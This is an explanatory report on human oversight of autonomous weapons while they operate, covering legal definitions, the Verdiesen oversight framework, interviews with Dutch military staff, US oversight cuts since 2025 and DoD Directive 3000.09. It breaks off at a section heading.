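# Oversight of autonomous weapons while they operate: who monitors, who authorises and where the chain breaks

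## What autonomous weapons are and what oversight during an attack involves

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles closing on a ship, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) by the international lawyer Aurel Sari. So far, armed forces have used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, aircraft, radars and warships, in places with few civilians. Better sensors and software now allow these weapons to attack more kinds of target in a wider range of places.

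When a person activates an autonomous weapon, it starts searching for targets on its own. A strike may follow within seconds or much later. Armed forces have procedures for approving a weapon beforehand and for reviewing an attack afterwards. Oversight during an attack covers the period in between, when the weapon is searching and a person may or may not be able to notice a mistake and stop it.

### What counts as autonomous

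The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons defines the term almost exactly as above. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines it similarly. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, and the weapon applies force when the measurements fit a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The weapon does not need to use AI. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves, weapons that lock on to a target a person has already picked, and software that recommends targets to an officer.

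Defining autonomous weapons is awkward because a person always chooses something about the target. An operator who fires a missile at a radar that has already been located has chosen the target, while one who sends a weapon to look for radars of a certain type has chosen only a category and leaves the weapon to find a particular radar. Governments argued for years about where to draw the line between these cases in a UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human operator set the target's parameters. A June 2026 draft then excluded weapons whose users determine the specific target or group of targets. In a United Nations transcript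 from late in the talks, the chair reconciles the two rules by explaining that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people fix only a class of targets and the weapon determines which members of it to attack.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a later transcript from the United Nations (2026). Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the convention's 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements of a definition. Those elements are not yet binding, since the convention's review conference in November did not open treaty negotiations, as Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Experts still disagree about whether mines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated ones, but Sari would exclude them because a mine goes off in response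 to whatever disturbs it, without selecting among possible targets.

### A ship's gun, a loitering munition and a group of drones

Once its crew has switched it on, the Phalanx searches the sky, detects an object, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. Britain argued in 2018 that a gun like this does not really select its targets, because it detects them by parameters its controller has set. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can therefore depend on what "select" means. For oversight, the conditions in which the gun is used matter more than the definition. It defends the ship that carries it, its targets are incoming missiles and other projectiles, and the ICRC notes that the operators of such defensive systems can cancel or suspend an attack.

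A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. The Israeli-made Harpy is the standard example. Before launch, its users program an area and a library of radar signatures belonging to hostile air defences. The Harpy flies there, orbits, compares each radar emission it picks up with the library, and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent before impact, the weapon breaks off the attack. Its users can launch it without knowing where any radar is, and they know little more than the category of target and the area. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, treat this as the core problem with autonomous weapons: at activation, the user does not know the specific target, or the time and place of the strike. The Harpy's automatic abort is a limited safeguard because it depends only on the radar's emission,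 which is the same whether the radar is next to a crowded apartment block or in a desert.

With a group of drones, the category can change during the flight. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the online security law forum Just Security, describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. This raises the question of whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation. A person selected a specific group at launch, but the target has in effect become tanks somewhere in the area, and no person has made a new decision. The ICRC also warns that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, which arises from the drones'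 interaction and which a commander could forecast only as a range of probabilities.

The ICRC also reports, without giving a count, that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. This describes current practice, in which many of the weapons stay fixed in place and most operate where there are no civilians, but the ICRC also describes a trend towards loitering munitions and swarms. Its finding about supervision therefore applies much better to the Phalanx than to the case of the scattered tanks.

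### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually sort these weapons by the human's place in a decision loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for approval of each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With humans out of the loop, it attacks and nobody is in a position to stop it. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its category of operator-supervised ones.

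The match is only rough. A weapon is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense if it engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, but the selection doesn't have to be recent. The brigade's officer in the tank example could therefore count as "in the loop" because of a decision made twenty minutes earlier.

The same weapon can also be given different labels. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission and a person may step in. Yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act as well as on what it can technically do. There is also disagreement about how autonomously the Turkish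 Kargu-2 drone operated in Libya. A 2021 UN report described its use there without a data connection between operator and munition, and some analysts inferred that it had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says that a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes.

The labels mainly record who has the final say on paper. They don't show whether that person can see the target, has more than a second or two to decide, or has a working radio. An officer who approves whatever the screen proposes still counts as "in the loop". Sari reports that some governments in the UN talks worried that a weapon might fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if a person merely rubber-stamped its proposals.

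The labels do at least indicate whether a weapon will attack if the person doesn't respond. A weapon that needs approval will hold its fire, while one that attacks unless the person vetoes it will go ahead.

### Authorising, monitoring, intervening and answering for it

Discussions of "human control" often conflate four activities that different people may perform at different times. Suppose a ship's captain orders the crew to switch a defensive gun to automatic fire (authorisation). A sailor follows the radar picture (monitoring), sees that the gun is tracking an airliner and hits the switch to hold fire (intervention). If the sailor is too late, the captain will have to explain the attack to an inquiry and answer for it (accountability).

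Authorisation, monitoring and the ability to stop an attack can each exist without the others. The captain authorised the gun's use, but nobody authorised an attack on that aircraft. Real-time authorisation means approving a particular attack after the weapon is activated and before it strikes, and an autonomous weapon, by definition, can work without it. Monitoring means following the weapon closely enough to notice an error while there is still time to stop it. A sailor who can watch the weapon but has no switch cannot stop it. Having a switch is not much better if the sailor doesn't know what the weapon is doing, because they would be guessing when to use it.

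Governments agree most easily that people must answer for an attack. Boulanin and colleagues cite a principle the UN group affirmed in 2019, that people must keep responsibility because accountability cannot pass to machines. But this duty does not stop an attack, except to the extent that the prospect of answering for it makes people careful beforehand. Responsibility can also be hard to assign. If the drones hunting scattered tanks break the law, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

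Control and oversight also need separating. Control is the steering of the weapon by those who use it, the operator and the commander. Oversight is the checking of that use by someone else, who can demand an explanation or order a stop. Boulanin and colleagues describe three kinds of control measure:

- limits on the weapon, such as the type of target, the area, the duration and fail-safe mechanisms
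- limits on the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out
- arrangements that let the user supervise the weapon and intervene

People settle most of the first two before activation. The third gives a person something to do after activation, but that person is still the user. An operator who supervises a weapon conscientiously is exercising control over it and, to some extent, assessing their own conduct.

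### The chain from weapon to person and back

Whether the person who might stop an attack is the operator or an outside overseer, six things have to happen in order:

1. The weapon reports what it is doing, including what it has picked as a target.
2. The report arrives.
3. A person understands it well enough to recognise an error.
4. That person has the authority to stop the attack.
5. A command goes back before the strike.
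6. The weapon obeys.

If one of these six links fails, the other five do not help during that attack. An excellent display, for example, does not help an operator whose radio is dead or who must first telephone a superior for permission. If, for illustration, each link held 95 times in 100 and failures were independent, all six would hold together only about 74 times in 100 (0.95 to the sixth power). Real failures are not independent. Jamming can cut off the weapon's report and the operator's command at once, for instance, so the true figure might be better than this calculation suggests. But the chain cannot work more often than its weakest link, so if one link works only half the time, the chain works at most half the time, even if the other five are perfect.

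The weakest point in oversight differs from weapon to weapon. A crew defending its own ship has its gun close by, but an incoming missile leaves little time to understand a report and act on it. The Harpy attacks on a match without seeking confirmation, so a person who wanted to prevent a strike would have to learn of the match and get a command through when the attack was already beginning. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that, according to Just Security, can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. A force buys that ability so that the weapon keeps working when the radio link is lost, but without the link an operator cannot receive reports from the weapon or send it commands.

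### The legal duties at stake

The errors that matter most here are breaches of three duties in the law of war. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, military objectives and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack, under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

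The facts behind all three can change after activation. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that soldiers requisition for a ride to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target during the ride and generally not at other times. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering or falling wounded.

Lawyers disagree about how the duty to assess an attack applies to autonomous weapons. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation and that users must make their legal assessment then, because no human makes a decision later. In its view, the assessment must cover every strike the weapon might carry out across the whole area and period, allowing for changes users can reasonably foresee. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the particular object about to be hit, so nobody can discharge it in full at activation. Knowing that rocket launchers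 are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher rather than a lorry. On this analysis, the operator of a weapon like the Harpy determines beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, while the weapon does at least part of the work of gathering information, assessing its reliability and identifying the individual emitter.

Sari's reading seems closer to the words of Article 57, which refer to "the objectives to be attacked", but it has the uncomfortable result that a machine carries out part of a legal duty. The ICRC's reading keeps the judgement with a person, but that person must foresee a great deal, which the ICRC accepts is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. The ICRC also wants a treaty to require effective supervision and timely intervention. On its reading, the supervisor provides a further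 check on a judgement that someone has already made. Sari's reading leaves part of the verification to be done while the weapon searches, and if no person can follow the search, the weapon completes the verification alone.

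## Why no institution watches the weapon while it operates

If anyone follows an autonomous weapon's search, it is usually the operator or commander. Armed forces also have people who check how others use weapons, such as legal advisers, inspectors and, in some countries, military police who report to a prosecutor. They do most of their work before a weapon goes into action or after it has struck.

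Ilse Verdiesen, who wrote her doctorate at Delft University of Technology with support from the Royal Netherlands Army, looked for the places in this sequence where a check is missing. With her supervisors, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, she developed the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a grid of nine boxes. Much of the debate at the time was about "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners had popularised for whatever people should keep when weapons become autonomous. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) explains that she chose to study oversight instead because disciplines define control differently and the literature on meaningful human control offers no consistent, usable concept. Control in the engineer's or the soldier's sense also implies the power to cause or prevent an outcome, and she thinks nobody has that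 power once an autonomous weapon is on its way. Her definition of oversight includes institutions as well as operators.

### Nine boxes

The rows of the grid are three layers. The technical layer is the weapon with its sensors and software. The human-machine layer consists of the people who operate and command it, and the governance layer of the institutions that supervise those people. The columns are the periods before, during and after a weapon's use. For ordinary weapons, the Dutch armed forces have something to put in every box:

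| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Evaluation of the mission for parliament, sometimes with a second review five years later |
| Human-machine | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility, targeting process | Forward air controller, who can apply different levels of control to a weapon's release | After-action report on each use of a weapon |
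| Technical | Weapon control status, a setting for how tightly people control the weapon | Feedback loop in some guided missiles; none in most weapons | Battle damage assessment |

In an air strike on an arms depot, a mandate gives the force its tasks but contains nothing specific about weapons. Rules of engagement turn the mandate into orders that limit when and against whom people in the field may use force. Targeting staff then work through six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available means, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment of the result. Near the depot, a forward air controller, a soldier who directs aircraft on to targets, clears the pilot to release the bomb. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, the commander files a report that goes through the military police to the public prosecutor, and the government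 accounts to parliament for the mission as a whole.

The governance box for the period of use was the hardest to fill because the three researchers found no process in the academic literature by which an institution oversees a weapon while it is in use. They filled it with the targeting process used in Dutch practice, but noted that no independent institution monitors that process. Military staff reflect on their own decisions, and anyone who breaks the law answers to a military court only later.

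### What autonomy does to the middle column

People still set an autonomous weapon's goals. The framework calls the weapon's freedom "executive autonomy", meaning that the weapon chooses how to reach a goal somebody else has fixed, such as destroying air-defence radars in a certain area. The instruments in the first column therefore still work, at least in form. A mandate can limit the mission, rules of engagement can limit the targets, and an operator enters the criteria. In the last column, analysts can still inspect the damage and a commander can write a report.

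During use, the technical layer does more in an autonomous weapon than in an ordinary shell or a heat-seeking missile. The shell has no feedback after firing, and the missile only corrects its course. An autonomous weapon repeatedly compares what it senses with its criteria and acts on the result until it strikes or aborts.

The human-machine layer loses its means of control when people no longer clear each strike. A forward air controller can withhold clearance for a particular bomb on a particular depot. With a loitering munition like the Harpy, the last clearance comes at launch. Somebody has approved the goal, but nobody controls the particular actions by which the weapon reaches it. Some weapons do accept commands in flight, but the framework leaves open whether an operator could intervene effectively, given how fast and complex these weapons are.

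The targeting process in the governance layer continues, but staff can vet only the targets they know about before launch. If the weapon finds its own target an hour later, during the execution phase, no targeting officer has vetted that choice, and the next phase only assesses what happened. No independent body monitors the strike as it happens either.

These two gaps have different origins. Autonomy removes the controller from the human-machine box, but the governance box already lacked an independent monitor, and armed forces have bombed depots for decades without one. For most of that time, a person at the point of release could at least partly make up for the missing institution by refusing to go ahead. When autonomy removes that person, only the weapon's own feedback loop remains.

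### What a later inquiry has to work with

The gaps also weaken the checks that come afterwards. The framework takes its idea of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who in 2007 defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats accountability as one of several forms of control, including direct orders, which don't oblige anyone to explain anything.

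Suppose a Harpy destroys a radar beside a clinic and a prosecutor asks the commander why. The commander can explain the choice of area and the library of radar signals, but may know no better than the prosecutor why the weapon dived on that emitter at that moment or who was nearby. The after-action report then records the launch and the explosion but little in between, and no outside body has a record to compare it with. A parliamentary evaluation that draws on such reports lacks the same information.

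Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum separate three ways in which an explanation can fail. Investigators may be unable to get the information out of the machine, the operators may be unable to interpret it even if an expert could, or there may be no institution that presses the operators for an account. Repairing one of these failures doesn't repair the others, since a perfect flight recorder is of little use if nobody demands the recording. In addition, the UN or NATO writes the mandate while a national government reviews the mission, and the review's findings often fail to reach the next mandate.

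This part of the argument conflates two reasons for watching a weapon, preventing a bad attack and explaining one afterwards. Prevention requires somebody to see the attack coming, but a recording is enough to explain it, provided the recording survives and somebody can read it. A court could therefore manage without an independent live monitor if the weapon kept good logs. The missing institution seems to matter more for prevention than for accountability, and how much it matters for accountability depends on the weapon. A ship's gun is still there after the attack with whatever it recorded, while a loitering munition is destroyed along with any logs stored on board.

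### What Dutch soldiers and officials said about control during use

*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, applies the framework to the Royal Netherlands Army. Schipper analysed three policy documents, from the Dutch parliament, NATO and two Dutch advisory councils, and drew on eleven interviews with four commanders, two policymakers, two legal advisers, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander. The interview with the drone commander came from a related study.

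Respondents put a lot of trust in the targeting process. A legal adviser described how staff identify targets, choose among them and settle the details of the attack, down to the bomb's angle of entry and whether its fuse has a delay. They estimate the civilian harm for each choice of weapon and check whether the military benefit can justify it. For a planned strike, this can take weeks or months. When soldiers walk into an ambush, someone at a lower level makes the legal decision with much less information. Either way, the process depends on a person's judgement. One officer would accept more harm to nearby civilians to eliminate a very important target than to eliminate a minor one, and did not believe a device could make that assessment.

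The respondents had less to offer on control after launch. A former officer who now works in the drone industry said a commander would set the weapon's area, time window and permitted targets beforehand, and might also require it to report and wait for approval. A former commander thought that a weapon with low confidence in an identification should hold its fire and refer the case to a person, "assuming there is a connection". Another respondent wondered what would happen if the weapon got the identification wrong. Referral would not catch a mistake made with high confidence, because the weapon would not refer the case.

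Schipper concludes that once a force has delegated the choice of targets, the only governance during the attack is what somebody authorised beforehand. On this reading, both of the framework's gaps are real. A person may keep the formal authority to intervene but might be unable to use it when time is short or communications are poor.

The thesis also identifies a weakness in the technical box before use that the framework had not singled out. If nobody can steer the weapon later, the middle column depends on the instructions given in the left-hand column being right from the start, and respondents doubted that anyone could write them well enough. An army can tell a weapon to attack only when its confidence in an identification exceeds 95 per cent. But there is no accepted way to work out how that figure compares with how well a soldier identifies targets, or how it holds up with terrain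 or vehicles that were not in the training data.

The respondents, who had experience of reporting, said that every use of force leads to an after-action report of varying quality, but only some lead to a battle damage assessment. Soldiers may feel that a truthful report betrays a comrade. After the Dutch air strike on Hawija in Iraq in 2015, which killed dozens of civilians, the initial reports gave the collateral damage as "none" when "unknown" would have been accurate, and the imagery of the damage went missing for a time. A piloted aircraft carried out that strike, so an inquiry can lack good evidence even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

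Several respondents even expected autonomous weapons to improve the evidence available to investigators. These weapons need sensors to work and can log what the sensors detect, and investigators could replay the mission in a simulation. One respondent remarked that human witnesses remember selectively, especially when punishment is possible. But a loitering munition's logs are usually destroyed with it. Respondents suggested sending an observation drone along, and one questioned whether anyone should want a weapon that needs an external sensor to account for its actions.

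The thesis is weak evidence that the two boxes are empty. The Dutch army was still experimenting with autonomy when the interviews took place in April and May 2025, so respondents were describing plans. Schipper had no access to classified procedures and acknowledges that respondents may have favoured accounts that suited their institution. The method is also somewhat circular, because Schipper turned the framework's layers into interview questions and coding categories, which made the answers likely to fit the framework. The conclusion about the middle column therefore rests more on what "autonomous" means than on anything respondents had seen. The interviews are better evidence about current targeting and reporting.

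### How far the inference carries

The original argument that this gap exists rests on a literature search and the instruments of one country. The search found no process for overseeing weapons in use, but one may still exist, particularly since armed forces keep many of their procedures secret. The three researchers left testing the framework in other fields, such as self-driving vehicles and firefighting, to later work, and Schipper wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet tested its effectiveness in military practice. The procedures that Verdiesen later simulated cover mission planning before a flight and evaluation after it, but not the flight itself.

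Another major reason the human-machine box is empty is the framework's definition of a fully autonomous weapon. It comes from a 2015 report by two Dutch advisory councils, which defined it as a weapon that people deploy on the understanding that they cannot stop the attack once it has begun. This definition rules out human control during the attack. A 2021 definition from the same councils, which Schipper quotes, has no such condition. Neither does the ICRC's, which includes guns like the Phalanx that a crew can switch off. According to the ICRC, a person supervises almost all the autonomous weapons now in service. The human-machine gap is therefore certain for a munition that accepts no commands after launch, but for other weapons its size depends on radio links, time and displays.

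Whether the governance box is filled depends largely on what "independent" means. A senior commander who follows a strike on a video feed is separate from the operator and may be able to order a halt. A legal adviser in the operations room may also be able to stop the attack, if the commander listens. If that is enough for oversight, some forces probably have it for some attacks. If oversight must come from a body outside the chain of command, the Dutch armed forces lack it for every kind of weapon, so the gap is weak evidence of a problem specific to autonomy. There is some case for the stricter reading, because a commander who has just approved an attack is poorly placed to doubt it, but ordinary air strikes don't meet that standard either.

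Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch lawyer who has studied how armed forces choose their targets, made a broader objection in 2019, before the framework appeared. She argued that debates about autonomous weapons focus on one operator and one machine, while in practice the many people involved in targeting share control. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building it hits. Hardly anyone seems to control that attack if only the pilot's knowledge counts, but the force controls it closely if we include what analysts, planners and lawyers know after weeks of studying the building. The absence of a person at the last moment therefore does not prove a lack of control.

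Verdiesen and her colleagues share Ekelhof's complaint about the lone operator, which is partly why they added a governance layer. They differ from her over what the targeting staff's earlier work can achieve once the weapon is searching. Ekelhof's argument is a good answer to the claim that nobody is in control, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody is watching. Shared control works in the case of the building because the staff have studied what the bomb will hit. Before a Harpy's launch, the staff have studied only an area and a type of emitter, and none of them knows more than the operator about the particular radar the weapon finds an hour later. Ekelhof's argument is strongest for short attacks on known targets, and it weakens the longer and more widely a weapon searches.

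### Why armed forces have not filled the gap

Several explanations fit this evidence, but they are inferences that none of these studies set out to test. One is habit. Most weapons are fire-and-forget, with no feedback after launch. Checking a shell in flight adds nothing to checking it before firing, because the target is already settled and nobody can intervene. Armed forces built their procedures around such weapons, with lawyers and planners involved before the shot and investigators after it.

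Purchasing also concentrates review before a weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states bound by it to examine the legality of a new weapon while they study, develop or acquire it. In the Netherlands, the ministry's materiel organisation tests the weapon, defence lawyers approve it, and a single procurement agency, COMMIT, handles all direct dealings with manufacturers. Schipper found no formal trigger for a second review when a supplier updates the software or when a unit uses the weapon outside the conditions it was designed for. The people who understand how the software behaves have largely finished their work by the time a unit deploys the weapon, and the unit has no direct contact with the manufacturer. This hardly matters for a rifle, but a weapon that identifies targets with software may behave differently after an update or in a different landscape, and no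 office is responsible for detecting the change.

Command responsibility also gives armed forces a reason to avoid outside oversight. Schipper's respondents repeatedly described the commander as the person who decides whether to delegate anything to the weapon and who answers for the result. An outside body with the power to halt an attack would share that authority, and it would have to share the blame if soldiers died because of a halt. However, one respondent pointed out that nobody can fairly hold a commander accountable for a failure the commander could not have foreseen.

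Secrecy and speed only partly explain why no institution watches the weapon while it operates. Targeting draws on intelligence that forces guard closely, and in an ambush there is scarcely time to consult a lawyer, let alone an institution. Yet Dutch prosecutors, who are outside the armed forces, receive a report on every use of force, so outsiders can evidently handle sensitive material. There is also time to watch a munition that circles for a long while before it strikes, if the communications link holds. Speed is therefore a poor reason for having no outside monitor on a slow search, though it is a good one in the case of a ship's defensive gun.

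### American checks cut since 2025

Because nobody outside the operating unit watches an attack, more depends on the checks before and after it. In the United States, two bodies did much of that checking, and the Pentagon has cut both since 2025. The cuts removed some of the checks that compensated for the lack of outside monitoring during attacks. They did not create that gap, since neither body was responsible for following an individual weapon during an attack.

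One is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 because it was concerned that the Pentagon had no clear and independent view of how well weapons worked, CBS News reports. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut more than half its staff. He argued that it performed redundant functions and slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former senior defence officials told the magazine that the cuts might well speed up delivery but risked the loss of critical independent oversight.

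Figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, about half the May total. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Several factors contributed, and the staff cuts don't account for all of the drop. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It also raised the question of whether they needed more secure workspace for classified programmes.

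The fast-track programmes may matter most for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon uses them to field new technology without the usual steps. In fiscal year 2024 the test office received $10.6 million specifically to extend its oversight to these programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The published totals don't separate autonomous weapons from other programmes, so it is unclear how many autonomous weapons reach troops without the office's scrutiny.

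The office has also taken all its public reports off its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), so outsiders can see less of what it finds. In Bovens's terms, the public is a forum that no longer receives the office's account. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation for the removal.

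The other body, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, came closer to monitoring weapons while they operate. The Pentagon launched its action plan in August 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions, according to the department's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026). The programme placed staff at every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations, to advise commanders on risks to civilians. Congress wrote its central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law in 2023, according to Hunke of the advocacy group CIVIC. The plan also called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The mapping was meant to improve the planning of attacks, but anyone who wanted to stop a weapon in mid-search because people had moved into its path would need the same information.

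Officials proposed major changes to the programme after February 2025, and the Pentagon ended funding for parts of it although Hegseth never publicly ruled on the proposals, according to a Stars and Stripes (2026) report on the inspector general's findings. The Just Security commentary *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* treats those findings as proof that the Pentagon is breaking its own policy and federal law. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Losing the database probably makes it harder to review earlier cases.

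The commanders who worked with these advisers had wanted to keep them. In early 2025 Hegseth polled them on three options: cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or abolishing the programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that nine chose the first option, the smallest cut, and two rejected all three and asked to keep everything. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, pressed to keep all 16 of its advisers and warned in a memo that losing them would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. Rose and Allam reported that in late August 2026 the Pentagon was considering whether to restore part of the programme.

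## What national rules and treaty talks require once a weapon is active

The test office and the civilian-protection staff that the Pentagon cut worked alongside Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapons that the Defense Department issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive covers how a weapon should behave after activation in more detail than most governments' published rules, but people carry out nearly all of its duties before activation.

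### Two senior reviews and a waiver

The US Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires approval from three senior officials for most autonomous weapons, both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

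At the first review, the officials check the design and plans to verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that realistic tests are planned. At the second review, they require proof that the tests covered an enemy's likely countermeasures, that operators have adequate training and a display they can understand, and that lawyers have finished their review.

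Much depends on the word "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human judgment also does not require manual control. The Research Service takes it to mean a broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who picks the search area and the launch time may therefore already have exercised it.

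Some weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, by firing at objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

A gun like the Phalanx fits the second exemption. To count as "operator-supervised", a weapon must let its operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive requires this ability for two exemptions, but not for approval in general. An attack weapon that its users cannot recall in flight goes to the three officials, who may approve it.

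A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures means that its earlier approval no longer covers it and both reviews must be repeated. The Dutch procedures that Schipper studied had no such formal trigger. The American definition of fielding also includes prototypes and fast-track purchases that troops use in operations. An autonomous weapon on a fast track is therefore formally required to undergo the same tests as any other, even if the Pentagon's depleted test office never examines it.

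In a case of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews and the list of things the reviewers must verify. The design rules, testing duties and legal review seem to still apply, because they appear elsewhere in the directive and the waiver clause does not mention them. But under a waiver, three people from outside the programme no longer have to confirm that anyone has followed them.

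US policy requires a separate legal review before the country buys or modifies a weapon, although the United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I and so is not bound by Article 36. The review can establish that a weapon can be used lawfully in the conditions its designers expect, but not that a particular attack would be lawful, because it is completed long before anyone knows where the attack will take place.

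### What the directive requires during the attack

One rule applies directly to a weapon in action. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time frame, area and other limits the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Limits on time and area are easy to build into a weapon because a clock and a navigation system can measure them, but the commander's intentions are harder to build in. Suppose a loitering munition, still within its search area and time window, detects a hostile radar that has moved next to a clinic. The commander would not have wanted this strike, but none of the weapon's measurements has crossed a limit, so nothing triggers the rule.

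Going back to the operator also requires a working communications link. A weapon out of contact can only end the engagement, and only if its software detects the problem. The 2012 version of the directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must plan for.

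For weapons that use AI, the directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles, which call for the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest thing to a general requirement for an off switch, but it does not specify who would notice the behaviour or how fast the weapon must respond. It also does not cover weapons that find their targets without AI, as a munition that compares radar signals with a stored library might.

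The directive also contains several duties to "monitor" a weapon over time, which do not include supervising its attacks. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design, data or surroundings that call for more testing, in coordination with the research chief and the test office. Before fielding, reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operations. These measures could prevent a bad strike from being repeated if someone reports it.

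| Duty | Who carries it out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval | Three officials at each review | Before development and before fielding |
| Legal review | Military departments, with the Pentagon's general counsel for weapons under senior review | Before purchase or modification |
| Staying within limits, or stopping or asking | Designers build it in; the weapon executes it | During the attack |
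| Understandable display, status feedback, procedures for switching functions off | Designers | Before fielding |
| Care in use, and compliance with the law and rules of engagement | Whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon | At activation, and afterwards as far as they can still act |
| Monitoring for changes that call for new tests | The owning service, with research and test officials | Throughout the weapon's service life |

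Two of these duties can be carried out during an attack, one by the weapon and the other by its users. The directive also sets up a working group of officials from across the department. The group supports the three officials in both senior reviews and, on request, advises the services on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems it may raise. None of its tasks involves monitoring an attack as it happens. The American policy therefore also lacks an independent institution watching during use, the box that Verdiesen and her colleagues could not properly fill from Dutch practice.

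### An overdue revision and three reports to Congress

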